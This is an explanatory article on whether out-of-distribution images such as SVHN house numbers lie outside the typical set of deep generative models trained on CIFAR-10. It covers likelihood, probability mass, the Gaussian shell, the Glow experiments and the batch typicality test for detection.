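# Whether out-of-distribution images lie outside the typical set of deep generative models

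## Likelihood, probability mass and the typical set

A deep generative model is a neural network that learns a probability distribution from examples. A model trained on images can generate new ones, and many such models can also assign any image a likelihood, which is its probability or probability density under the learned distribution. These models often fail to give low likelihoods to out-of-distribution (OOD) images, which come from a different source than the training data. For example, models trained on a standard collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles give higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to such photographs, although they never generate anything that looks like a house number. A popular explanation is that the house numbers lie outside the typical set, the region that nearly all samples come from. In high dimensions, the likeliest points can lie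 outside this region, so a sampler almost never produces them.

Classifiers should sometimes decline to answer, because they can be confidently wrong about inputs unlike their training data. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, cite a case where rotating a handwritten digit makes a network predict a different digit with high confidence. They also describe a remedy from Christopher Bishop (1994), which is to train a generative model on the same inputs as the classifier and withhold a prediction whenever an input's density is too low. This works only if unfamiliar inputs get low densities.

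### Models, scores and datasets

Three kinds of model recur in this literature. A normalizing flow is an invertible function f, built from neural network layers, that turns an image x into a vector with the same number of components. Its designers fix a simple distribution for those vectors, usually a standard Gaussian (independent components with mean 0 and variance 1). If g is the Gaussian's density, the change-of-variables formula gives the density of the image exactly:

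log p(x) = log g(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The last term measures how much f stretches or shrinks space around x. To generate an image, one draws a vector from the Gaussian and applies the inverse of f. Most of the experiments use Glow, a flow by Diederik Kingma and Prafulla Dhariwal.

Autoregressive models, such as PixelCNN and its descendants, put the color values of an image in a fixed order and predict each one from those before it. At each step the model outputs a probability for each of the 256 possible values. The probability of the image is the product of the probabilities assigned to the values that occur in it.

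A variational autoencoder (VAE) starts from a random vector, the latent code, which a decoder network turns into a distribution over images. The likelihood of an image is an average over all possible codes. Nobody can compute that average exactly for a deep decoder, so practitioners use a lower bound or a sampling estimate instead. Wu, Burda and colleagues (2016) proposed one such estimate, annealed importance sampling, in *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models*. For all three kinds of model, training adjusts the network to raise the average log-likelihood of the training images, or a bound on it.

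Flows assign probability densities, but stored pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255. Because a density has no upper limit, a flow could score arbitrarily high by concentrating density ever more tightly around those whole numbers. The usual remedy, described in *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015), is to add uniform noise between 0 and 1 to every value. The average log-density of the noisy images is then a lower bound on the average log-probability that a matching discrete model gives to the original images, which makes a flow's score comparable with PixelCNN's. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) still describes adding this noise as standard practice.

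Researchers usually report likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by d, the number of color values in the image. A lower score means the image is more likely. For a color image of 32 by 32 pixels, d is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) interprets the score as the number of bits that a compression scheme based on the model would need for each color value. An uncompressed value takes 8 bits. The Glow model of Nalisnick and colleagues averages 3.46 bits per dimension on photographs held out from its training set. If one 32 by 32 image scores only 0.1 bits per dimension lower than another, it is about 2³⁰⁷ times as likely.

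Researchers grade a detector of OOD images by plotting the share of OOD images it catches against the share of in-distribution images it wrongly flags, at every possible threshold. The area under that curve, the AUROC, is the chance that the detector ranks a random OOD image as more unusual than a random in-distribution one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A score below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank in-distribution images as more unusual than OOD ones. Bishop's rule is a one-sided likelihood test, since it flags only unusually low likelihoods. A two-sided test also flags unusually high ones. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) implements a two-sided test by measuring how far an image's likelihood is from the median for in-distribution images.

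The experiments draw on a small stock of public datasets.

| Dataset | What the images show | Usual format |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles, in ten classes | 32 × 32, color |
| CIFAR-100 | Objects, animals and scenes, in a hundred classes | 32 × 32, color |
| SVHN | House numbers photographed from the street | 32 × 32, color |
| CelebA | Faces of celebrities | Color, shrunk to 32 × 32 |
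| ImageNet | A very wide range of objects and animals | Color, shrunk to 32 × 32 |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 28 × 28, grayscale |
| FashionMNIST | Items of clothing | 28 × 28, grayscale |
| NotMNIST | Letters in many typefaces | 28 × 28, grayscale |

### Density and mass

If a coin that lands heads with probability 3/4 is tossed sixteen times, the most probable sequence is all heads, with probability (3/4)¹⁶, or about 1%. Any particular sequence with twelve heads and four tails is 81 times less probable, at about 0.012%. But there are 1,820 such sequences, and together they account for 22.5% of the probability, more than for any other number of heads.

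Likelihood is like the probability of the single sequence. A sampler's typical output depends on probability mass, the total probability of a group of outcomes. For a continuous model, the mass of a region is the integral of the density over that region, so a very dense region can hold almost no mass if it is small enough. Nalisnick and colleagues note that the density at one image can't be interpreted as a probability without integrating it over a region.

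Theis and colleagues repeat an earlier argument that likelihood and probability mass are only loosely related in high dimensions. In the example, a mixture gives 1% weight to a good image model and 99% to a useless one that outputs white noise. Samples from the mixture are noise 99% of the time, but the log-likelihood it assigns to any image is at most log 100, or 4.61 nats, lower than under the good model alone (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). That difference is small for 32 by 32 images, where the log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands of nats.

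Even if the good model's weight is cut to one part in 10²⁰, the log-likelihood falls by only 46 nats, or about 0.02 bits per dimension. A model could therefore give house numbers that tiny fraction of its probability mass, never produce one in any practical number of samples, and still assign each of them nearly the same log-likelihood as a model trained only on house numbers. It is harder to explain why a network trained on frogs and trucks should put high density on house numbers.

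### Entropy and the typical set

The information content of an outcome x is −log p(x): the less probable the outcome, the more information it carries. Entropy is the average information content of an outcome drawn from the distribution,

H[p] = E[−log p(x)]

The entropy of one toss of the biased coin is 0.811 bits, and the entropy of sixteen tosses is 12.98 bits. A sequence with twelve heads and four tails has an information content exactly equal to the sixteen-toss entropy. The all-heads sequence has an information content of only 6.64 bits, so it is too probable to be typical.

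The typical set makes this idea exact. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, take the definition from a standard textbook by Thomas Cover and Joy Thomas. For a small margin ε, the (ε, N)-typical set of a distribution p contains every sequence of N independent draws x₁, …, x_N that satisfies

H[p] − ε ≤ −(1/N) Σ log p(xₙ) ≤ H[p] + ε

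The quantity in the middle is the average information content of the N draws. By the law of large numbers, it converges to the entropy as N grows, a result known as the asymptotic equipartition property. So for large enough N, the typical set has probability greater than 1 − ε. "Equipartition" means that the set's members all have roughly the same probability.

Over sixteen tosses of the coin, the share of heads has a standard deviation of 10.8 percentage points, so the results still vary a good deal. Over 1,600 tosses the standard deviation is 1.1 points, and nearly every sequence that comes up has an information content close to 0.811 bits per toss. Only about 2¹²⁹⁸ of the 2¹⁶⁰⁰ possible sequences are like this, but together they hold nearly all the probability. All heads is still the single most probable sequence, but it is not one of them, because its information content is 0.415 bits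 per toss at any length.

N in this definition counts separate draws, which for an image model are separate images. The theorem applies only when N is large, but a detector that judges one image at a time has N = 1. Nalisnick and colleagues reply, in a footnote to the 2019 paper, that a single image already contains many numbers. If the density factorizes, so that log p(x) is a sum of one term per dimension, the law of large numbers can apply across the dimensions of one image instead of across a batch. Bobkov and Madiman (2010), in *Concentration of the information in data with log-concave distributions*, give a form of the typical set that suits this case: the points of n-dimensional space whose density lies between e^(−H−nε) and e^(−H+nε). The information content per dimension of these points is within ε of the average. However, neighboring pixels in a photograph are far from independent,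 and natural images may not meet the conditions of these theorems.

### The Gaussian shell

The example that nearly everyone in this debate reaches for is the standard Gaussian in d dimensions, which does meet the conditions. Fradelizi, Madiman and Wang (2015), in *Optimal Concentration of Information Content for Log-Concave Densities*, give the calculation in a few lines. The information content of a point x is

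−log p(x) = (d/2) log 2π + |x|²/2

so it depends on nothing but the squared distance from the center, |x|². That squared distance is a sum of d independent terms, each with mean 1 and variance 2. Its mean is therefore d and its standard deviation √(2d). For large d the spread is tiny beside the mean, and samples lie at a distance of about √d from the center.

Samples from a standard Gaussian in d dimensions typically lie at a distance of about √d from its center. For a CIFAR-10 image, d = 3,072 and this radius is about 55.4. *WAIC, but Why?* (Hyunsun Choi, Eric Jang and Alexander Alemi, 2018) uses the same figure. The distance has a standard deviation of only about 0.7, whatever the dimension, so nearly every sample falls between 53 and 58, in a thin layer called the Gaussian shell. Density is highest at the center and falls steadily outwards, but the volume at radius r grows as r to the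 power d − 1. The product of density and volume peaks close to √d and is negligible elsewhere.

Log-density is equally predictable. It depends on x only through |x|²/2, so its standard deviation is half that of |x|², or √(2d)/2 = √(d/2). For d = 3,072 that is about 39 nats, or 0.018 bits per dimension. Log-density is highest at the center of the distribution, the all-zero vector, where it exceeds the average by d/2 = 1,536 nats. That is 0.72 bits per dimension, or about 39 standard deviations, yet the all-zero vector will never appear in a sample. Nalisnick and colleagues illustrated this with a Gaussian centered on a uniformly gray image, none of whose samples look like the gray image.

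How far the center lies outside the typical set depends on the dimension. *The typical set and its relevance to Bayesian computation*, a blog post for users of the statistics program Stan, gives a ten-dimensional example in which the average log-density is −14.18 and the peak is −9.19. A margin of ε = 5 nats covers 97% of the samples and also includes the peak. The typical set forms a shell that excludes the center only when there are many dimensions. The post also points out that the typical set changes under a nonlinear change of coordinates, because such a change multiplies the density by a factor that varies from point to point. A nonlinear change to the brightness scale could therefore change which images count as typical.

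### What typicality cannot see

The definition depends only on an image's likelihood, which is why information theorists call it weak typicality; a stronger version also depends on how often each symbol occurs. Twelve heads in a row followed by four tails is exactly as typical, in the weak sense, as the same tosses in a jumbled order. In the Gaussian example, a vector with one component equal to 55.4 and 3,071 zeros lies in the middle of the shell. It looks nothing like a random draw, but it has the same density as a draw at the same distance from the center.

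In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) construct a distribution that differs from a two-dimensional Gaussian but has the same distribution of log-density under the Gaussian. They move each Gaussian sample onto the diagonal line, keeping its distance from the center, so the new points lie on a line instead of filling the plane. No test that uses only log-density can distinguish the two distributions better than chance, even with the true density. This includes tests that measure the distance between −log p(x) and the entropy. Similarly, two very different images with equal likelihoods are equally typical, so if one is out-of-distribution, membership in the typical set will not reveal it.

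### Three claims and two typical sets

Nalisnick and colleagues conjectured in 2019 that models give OOD images high likelihoods because a model's typical set and its regions of high density do not coincide. They concluded that a detector should check whether an input belongs to the typical set. Later authors call a version of this the typical set hypothesis, and *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) still uses the name while noting that the idea has critics. The proposal makes three separate claims, and evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence for another.

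The descriptive claim is that the OOD images lie outside the typical set. Anyone with a trained model and an estimate of its entropy can check this by measuring the images' likelihoods. By definition, images are outside the typical set if their likelihoods are far above the range of the model's own samples, and inside it if their likelihoods match those of the samples, however strange the images look.

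The causal claim is that high-dimensional geometry explains the high likelihoods. On this account, house numbers relate to photographs roughly as the center of the Gaussian relates to its shell, and even a perfect model would assign the house numbers high likelihoods. Finding that the images lie outside the typical set does not establish this, because estimation error, the difference between the learned distribution and the one that produced the data, could have the same effect. If a model fitted its data badly and left a spike of density where there should be none, images under the spike would also have excessive likelihoods and fall outside the typical set.

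The normative claim is that membership of the typical set is the right test of novelty. This claim can fail even where the geometric explanation is correct, because the test doesn't flag novel images with ordinary likelihoods. The test can also do well in practice where the geometric explanation is wrong, because a two-sided test flags excessively high likelihoods whatever their cause. Its success on images of house numbers would therefore not prove that the geometric explanation is correct.

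All three claims also depend on which distribution's typical set is meant. Nalisnick and colleagues define theirs for the model's distribution. Zhang and colleagues observe that later papers take the argument to be about the true data distribution, the unknown source of the training photographs, and they direct their criticism at that version. The two sets would be the same for a perfect model. When a model cannot match its data exactly, maximum likelihood training avoids giving any data point an extremely small probability, which, as Theis and colleagues point out, means putting a lot of mass in regions without data. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives a one-dimensional example in which the best-fitting Gaussian has a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. Its density is therefore highest at 0, a value that is highly atypical of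 the distribution that produced the data.

A likelihood from a trained network is direct evidence about the model's typical set, but it is evidence about the data's typical set only to the extent that the network has learned the data's distribution accurately. Nobody can compute the true density of a photograph to check that accuracy.

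## SVHN digits scored by models trained on CIFAR-10

In 2018 Nalisnick and colleagues tested whether modern generative models assign unfamiliar images low likelihoods, as Bishop's rule requires. They scored the SVHN test images with a Glow model that was trained on CIFAR-10 and small enough to fit on one graphics processor. They also scored MNIST with a Glow model trained on FashionMNIST. The table gives the results in bits per dimension, where lower values mean higher likelihood.

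| Images scored | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 3.386 | 2.902 |
| Held-out images from the same dataset | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| OOD images (SVHN or MNIST) | 2.389 | 1.833 |
| Random inputs | 15.773 | 8.686 |
| A constant image (mid-gray or black) | 0.589 | 0.339 |

On average, SVHN images score about one bit per dimension better than the CIFAR-10 images the model was trained on. The difference from held-out CIFAR-10 images is 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits over all 3,072 dimensions. An SVHN image with an average score therefore has about 2³³⁰⁰ times the density of a held-out CIFAR-10 image with an average score. Histograms show that the SVHN likelihoods are systematically higher, so the difference in averages is not due to a few extreme images.

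Random inputs, however, take almost 16 bits per dimension to encode, twice as many as an uncompressed value. So the model does not assign high likelihoods to every input outside its training data.

### Other models and datasets

RealNVP, an earlier flow, behaves like Glow, and so do PixelCNN and a VAE on both pairs of datasets. These models work very differently, so Glow's architecture can't be the whole explanation. Glow trained on CelebA gives higher likelihoods to SVHN than to faces. Glow trained on ImageNet gives higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN than to ImageNet, by a modest margin for the two CIFAR sets and a large one for SVHN.

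The effect disappears when the datasets swap roles. Glow trained on SVHN assigns lower likelihoods to CIFAR-10 than to SVHN, and Glow trained on MNIST assigns lower likelihoods to FashionMNIST than to MNIST. A detector tested only in this direction would appear to work very well.

Choi and Jang found the CIFAR-10 and SVHN reversal independently, also with Glow, in an early version of *WAIC, but Why?*. Models from 2026 still show it. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) uses a continuous flow, which gradually turns noise into an image. When the flow was trained on CIFAR-10, a one-sided likelihood test for SVHN had an AUROC of 0.105, compared with 0.980 when the datasets were swapped. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) reports corresponding AUROCs of 0.026 and 0.997 for a residual flow, another recent design. But Kim and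 Yoon's FashionMNIST model did not reproduce the MNIST reversal, and the same test had an AUROC of 0.88 on images resized to 32 by 32 pixels.

### High scores for images the model never generates

Of the inputs that Nalisnick and colleagues tested, the CIFAR-10 model assigned the highest likelihood to a gray image with every value equal to 128, and the FashionMNIST model to an all-black image. Other researchers had already noticed that generative models often give constant inputs the highest likelihoods. Real images that are nearly constant also get high likelihoods. When Bomatter and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 and SVHN test images together, simple images with constant backgrounds had the highest likelihoods. The most likely image and the least likely one both came from CIFAR-10.

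But the models don't generate the images they score so highly. Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) write that samples from the CIFAR-10 model never look like house numbers, and that nobody has seen the FashionMNIST model generate an all-black image.

The CIFAR-10 model gives house numbers higher likelihoods than its own training data, yet it never generates them. The combination is puzzling. If the model also generated house numbers, it would simply be a bad model of CIFAR-10. If it gave them low likelihoods, it would be working as Bishop intended.

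This is possible because the chance of sampling from a region depends on its probability mass, which is density multiplied by volume. If house numbers have 2³³⁰⁰ times the density of photographs and still never turn up in samples, the region they occupy must have less than 2⁻³³⁰⁰ times the volume of the photographs' region. Volume shrinks very quickly in high dimensions, so a 3,072-dimensional box is that much smaller than another if its sides are a little less than half as long.

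The scores are also compatible with the CIFAR-10 model assigning very little probability mass to house numbers. A Glow trained on SVHN averages 2.057 bits per dimension on held-out house numbers. The CIFAR-10 model does worse by 0.332 bits per dimension, or about 1,020 bits per image. As in the mixture example of Theis and colleagues, a model could score house numbers this well while giving them only 2⁻¹⁰²⁰ of its probability mass.

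### The volume term

Nalisnick and colleagues separately measured the two terms of Glow's log-likelihood, the Gaussian log-density of the latent vector f(x) and the volume term log |det ∂f/∂x|. The Gaussian term was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, but the volume term was much higher, so SVHN's total was higher. Moving a latent vector from the Gaussian shell to the exact center adds only 0.72 bits per dimension, so the Gaussian term could hardly have produced SVHN's whole lead of 1.075 bits per dimension.

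The volume term had also looked suspicious because it rewards a flow for being sensitive to small changes in the input, whereas researchers have long penalized neural networks for such sensitivity. So the team built CV-Glow (for "constant volume"), a version of Glow in which this term is the same for every image. Glow's layers split a vector in half and use one half to compute a scale and a shift for the other. The scales make the volume term differ between images, so the layers in CV-Glow only shift. Glow's other main operation mixes the color channels with fixed weights, so it stretches space equally for every image.

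SVHN images still got higher likelihoods than the CIFAR-10 training images. In CV-Glow, the constant-volume version of Glow, the difference can come only from the Gaussian term, so the latent vectors of SVHN images lie closer to the Gaussian's center, on average, than those of CIFAR-10 images.

Averaging the likelihoods of five independently trained Glows left the gap almost unchanged. Stopping early would not have helped either, because SVHN scored better than CIFAR-10 throughout training.

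### The second-order analysis

CV-Glow is simple enough for an approximate calculation of the gap. Let p be the model's density. The calculation starts by replacing log p with its second-order Taylor expansion around a point x₀, a quadratic surface with the correct height, slope and curvature at that point. Averaging this surface over SVHN images and over CIFAR-10 images, then subtracting, gives

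E_SVHN[log p(x)] − E_CIFAR[log p(x)] ≈ ∇log p(x₀) · (μ_SVHN − μ_CIFAR) + ½ Tr[H (Σ_SVHN − Σ_CIFAR)]

Here μ is the mean image of a dataset, Σ is its covariance matrix around x₀, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of log p at x₀. The value of log p at x₀ is the same in both averages, so it cancels.

The next step is to assume that both datasets have the same mean image and to use that image as x₀. The slope term then vanishes, so the gap depends only on the curvature of log p and the difference between the datasets' covariances. Where log p curves downward, the more widely spread dataset has the lower average log p.

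In CV-Glow the volume term is constant and has no curvature, so H comes entirely from the Gaussian. If the covariance matrices are also diagonal, so that different color values are uncorrelated, one term remains for each color channel c:

gap ≈ −(1/2σ²) Σ_c α_c² (V_c,SVHN − V_c,CIFAR)

V_c is the variance of channel c summed over all 1,024 pixel positions, σ² is the variance of the latent Gaussian, and α_c depends on the learned weights that mix the channels. With pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the three variances are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN, and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. Substituting them gives

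gap ≈ (12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²) / 2σ²

This can't be negative, so SVHN scores higher whatever weights the model has learned. The sign would be the same for any latent density whose logarithm curves downward everywhere, such as a Laplace or logistic density. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance.

The formula agrees with several of the other results. Swapping the datasets reverses the sign of the likelihood difference, as in the experiments. ImageNet has the largest variance, followed by the CIFAR sets and then SVHN, and the likelihoods under the ImageNet model run in the opposite order. Variance can also be reduced directly by moving pixel values toward 128, which makes the images grayer until they are flat gray. Doing this raised the likelihoods of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

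However, the approximation assumes a lot, and its creators call it crude:

- A Taylor expansion is accurate only near x₀, and most images are far from the mean image.
- The two mean images are not equal. At some positions they differ by nearly 38 brightness levels out of 255, so the slope term may not be negligible.
- Neighboring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, so the covariance matrices are not diagonal.
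- The derivation leaves out the derivatives of the networks that compute the shifts, although the shifts depend on the image.

These simplifications make the calculation close to one for a plain Gaussian, which also shows the reversal. The calculation does not apply to the standard Glow, whose volume term varies, or to PixelCNN and VAEs.

The formula predicts the direction of the gap better than its size. With the α values that fit a Gaussian with independent pixels to CIFAR-10, it gives SVHN a log-likelihood about 267 nats higher than CIFAR-10's, or 0.13 bits per dimension. The gap under the standard Glow is more than eight times as large, so the variance of individual pixels can't fully explain it. The 2018 paper ends by suggesting that the models capture low-level statistics instead of the content of images, but it does not conclude that the reversal is a defect.

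### How typicality entered the debate

The variance argument offers a reason why the model assigns high density to house numbers, but not why it never generates them. The 2018 paper touches on typicality only implicitly, when it discusses how close latent vectors lie to the mean. According to a footnote in the 2019 paper, the researchers raised the idea explicitly in a comment on OpenReview, a website that hosts peer reviews.

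In *WAIC, but Why?*, Choi, Jang and Alemi also considered typicality and used the Gaussian example to argue that a one-sided test may not be enough even with exact likelihoods. They came to doubt that typicality was the crucial factor, because a score that ignores it detected SVHN better than distance from the shell did.

In 2019 Nalisnick and colleagues made typicality their main explanation. They conjectured that SVHN falls in a high-density region outside the typical set of a model trained on CIFAR-10. Their reasons were that the images have many dimensions, that the FashionMNIST model never generates the all-black image, and that the CIFAR-10 model's samples include no house numbers. They argued by analogy with the Gaussian and did not derive SVHN's high density from any property of photographs.

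The analogy fits CV-Glow best, because its likelihood depends only on a latent vector's distance from the center. In the standard Glow, SVHN images have a lower Gaussian term than CIFAR-10 images, which implies that their latent vectors lie slightly farther from the center on average. Their high likelihood comes from the volume term. The conjecture can still be true of the standard Glow, but only as a claim about density in image space, not about SVHN latent vectors lying inside the shell.

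A fuller version of the explanation is that SVHN images have less texture than CIFAR-10 photographs, so their pixels are easier to predict. On this view, the model assigns SVHN images high density because they are simple, but doesn't generate them because they lie outside its typical set.

If a model trained on CIFAR-10 behaves like a high-dimensional Gaussian, the log-likelihoods of its samples should fall in a narrow band. The conjecture that out-of-distribution (OOD) images lie outside the typical set predicts that SVHN digits have log-likelihoods above this band, so a two-sided test should detect them. Nalisnick and colleagues built such a test for batches of images. An OOD image with a log-likelihood inside the band would be evidence against the conjecture.

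If the geometric account is right, the reversal should also persist as models fit photographs better, whereas it should eventually shrink if estimation error is responsible. The reversal was still present in 2026, but models are still imperfect, so this is compatible with both explanations.

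## A batch test for membership of the typical set

In June 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues proposed a test for whether a batch of M images, all from one source, comes from the model's own distribution. The test uses only the images' likelihoods, needs no examples of OOD images, and works with any model whose likelihood researchers can compute or closely approximate.

The rule comes straight from the definition of the typical set. A batch counts as in-distribution if its average information content lies within a margin ε of the entropy, and as OOD otherwise. Deep generative models have no formula for their entropy, and the definition leaves ε open, so the algorithm estimates both from data:

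1. Average the negative log-likelihood over all the training images. The result, Ĥ, serves as the entropy.
2. From images held out of training, draw K random batches of M images each, with replacement. Statisticians call this bootstrapping.
3. For each of these batches, calculate the gap |average negative log-likelihood − Ĥ|.
4. Set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the K gaps.
5. Calculate the same gap for a new batch, and flag the batch if its gap exceeds the threshold.

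Taking the absolute value makes the test two-sided. The first four steps can run before any new images arrive, but each batch size needs its own threshold. K was 50 in the experiments, so the threshold was close to the largest gap among 50 normal batches. Larger values of K changed little.

The bootstrap uses held-out images so that the threshold allows for overfitting. With Glow's 2018 scores on CIFAR-10, a very large batch of held-out photographs would have a gap of about 0.078 bits per dimension, and a very large batch of house numbers a gap of about 0.997. If the bootstrap used the training images instead, the threshold would shrink towards zero as batches grew, eventually falling so far below 0.078 that the test would flag every large batch of new photographs.

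### Results for batches

Nalisnick and colleagues set aside 5,000 test images from each dataset for the bootstrap, divided another 5,000 into batches, and repeated the procedure ten times with different splits. The table shows the average share of batches that the test flagged under Glow.

| Glow trained on | Source of the batches | 2 images | 10 images | 25 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 (false alarms) | 1% | 1% | 1% |
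| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| SVHN | SVHN (false alarms) | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| SVHN | ImageNet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST (false alarms) | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 8% | 69% | 100% |

With batches of at least ten images, the test easily detects SVHN under the CIFAR-10 model and MNIST under the FashionMNIST model, the pairs on which Bishop's one-sided rule fails. It also flagged every ten-image MNIST batch under a PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST and 94% under a VAE, with 4% false alarms in both cases. It failed on some other pairs, such as NotMNIST under PixelCNN.

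The two-sample t-test, a much older method, did almost as well. It checks whether two groups have the same mean, without using entropy or a typical set. Nalisnick and colleagues applied it to the log-likelihoods of the batch and of the training images. Under the CIFAR-10 model, it flagged 44% of two-image SVHN batches and all ten-image ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1% to 2%.

*Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues, 2022) relates the typicality test to the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of the distance between two samples. This measure averages some features over each sample and calculates how far apart the averages are. If the only feature is the log-likelihood, the distance equals the gap in the typicality test, so the test compares the average log-likelihoods of two sets of images. The test's results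 show that SVHN and CIFAR-10 differ in this average, which was already clear in 2018, and that ten images are enough to detect the difference. The results would look the same if estimation error had caused the difference.

### Why batch size matters

Suppose the log-likelihoods of normal images follow a bell curve, and those of novel images follow the same curve shifted up by 1.5 standard deviations. A band extending two standard deviations either side of the normal mean contains about 95% of normal images. It also contains about 69% of novel images, because its upper edge is half a standard deviation above the novel mean.

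Averaging over M independent images reduces the standard deviation to 1/√M, so for ten images the band that contains 95% of normal batches shrinks to ±0.63. The novel images still average 1.5, which is 4.7 standard deviations of the mean from the center. Only about 0.3% of novel ten-image batches fall inside the band, compared with 45% of novel two-image batches inside the wider band for that size.

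This simple model fits Glow's results on SVHN quite well. With a false-alarm rate of 1% and a shift of about 1.7 standard deviations, the test would flag 43% of two-image batches and more than 99% of ten-image batches. The measured figures were 42% and 100%. Under the same assumptions, the test would flag only about 19% of single SVHN images.

A single image gives the test only a weak signal, which is surprising if the model resembles a high-dimensional Gaussian. For a standard Gaussian with as many dimensions, SVHN's lead in log-likelihood over held-out photographs would be about 60 standard deviations, so one image would be enough. The need for a batch implies that the log-likelihoods of photographs vary much more than they would under such a Gaussian.

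### Single images

Most applications require classifying images one at a time. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Morningstar, Ham and colleagues, 2020) points out that a batch test assumes the images are either all in-distribution or all OOD. Unusually high and unusually low likelihoods in the same batch can also cancel out in the average.

For M = 1, the test becomes a two-sided likelihood test whose score is the distance between an image's negative log-likelihood and Ĥ. Bergamin and colleagues call this the hardest setting. The table gives AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD dataset. Wang and colleagues measured distance from the median in-distribution likelihood, while the other two teams measured it from the training average.

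| Model | Measured by | One-sided test | Two-sided test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive model (PixelCNN++) | Wang and colleagues | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Multivariate Gaussian fitted to pixels | Wang and colleagues | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| VAE with 64 latent dimensions | Wang and colleagues | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| VAE with 512 latent dimensions | Wang and colleagues | 0.04 | 0.85 |
| Glow | Morningstar and colleagues | 0.064 | 0.870 |
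| Continuous flow (2026) | Bomatter and colleagues | 0.105 | 0.790 |

The two-sided test raises the AUROC from far below chance to 0.79, but it still ranks 21% of image pairs wrongly, placing the photograph farther from the center than the house number.

The bell-curve model predicts results in this range. Let a be the AUROC of the one-sided test, which is the chance that a novel image has a lower likelihood than a normal one. Measure both log-likelihoods from the normal mean, and call them X for the novel image and Y for the normal one. The novel image is farther from the center exactly when X − Y and X + Y have the same sign. If both groups follow bell curves with equal spread, these two quantities are independent, and each is negative with probability a. The two-sided AUROC is therefore

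a² + (1 − a)²

A shift of 1.5 standard deviations gives a = 0.14 and a two-sided AUROC of 0.75. For Glow, a = 0.064 predicts an AUROC of 0.88, and the measured value was 0.87.

For the multivariate Gaussian, the formula predicts 0.96, far above the measured 0.76. The shortfall comes from photographs with very low likelihood. Under this model, a photograph is more likely than a house number in only 2% of pairs, but it is farther from the median in 24%. So in at least 22% of pairs, the photograph lies farther below the median than the house number lies above it, and the two-sided test ranks the photograph as more unusual.

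The images that the test ranks as most unusual support this. When Bomatter and colleagues pooled the CIFAR-10 and SVHN test images, most of the 150 with the highest typicality scores were simple photographs from CIFAR-10. Morningstar and colleagues examined the false alarms and found photographs with uniform backgrounds, which have very high likelihoods, and photographs with noisy backgrounds, which have very low likelihoods.

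Better models have not made the single-image test reliable. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) reports that two models that generate an image from coarse to fine scored 2.36 and 2.35 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.35 for Glow. But the typicality test for single SVHN images had AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.74 under these models, lower than Morningstar and colleagues had found with Glow.

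The second side of the test also worsens detection where Bishop's rule already works. For CIFAR-10 images under a Glow trained on SVHN, Morningstar and colleagues found that AUROC fell from 0.990 with a one-sided test to 0.970 with the typicality test. Bomatter and colleagues found that it fell from 0.980 to 0.954 with their flow.

SVHN as a set is therefore atypical for a model trained on CIFAR-10, although many single SVHN images are not. The typical set for M = 10 consists of batches of ten images, and a batch can lie outside it even when most of its images individually have ordinary likelihoods. Typicality doesn't fully explain why the model never generates house numbers, because many of them have likelihoods that are common among CIFAR-10 images. Something other than an unusual likelihood must keep those out of its samples.

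### Whose typical set the test measures

A model's typical set is centered on the model's entropy, which can be estimated by generating many images from the model and averaging their negative log-likelihoods. Nalisnick and colleagues tried this first, but detection was markedly better when they averaged over the training images instead. With the sample-based estimate, the test flagged none of the NotMNIST batches of 10 or 25 images under the FashionMNIST model, compared with 69% and 100% in the main experiment. Under a Glow trained on ImageNet, detection of two-image SVHN batches fell from 78% to 29%, although ten-image batches were still easy to detect. The sample-based estimate did better in only one case, two-image MNIST batches under the FashionMNIST model.

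The two estimates have different targets. With p_θ for the model's density, they are

- average over samples: E[−log p_θ(x)] for x drawn from the model, which is the model's entropy;
- average over training images: E[−log p_θ(x)] for x drawn from the data, which is the cross-entropy between the data and the model.

A perfect model would give real images and its own samples the same average score, but an imperfect model can score them quite differently. The test that worked best therefore uses a band around the average score of real images. Strictly speaking, this band defines neither the model's typical set nor that of the true data distribution.

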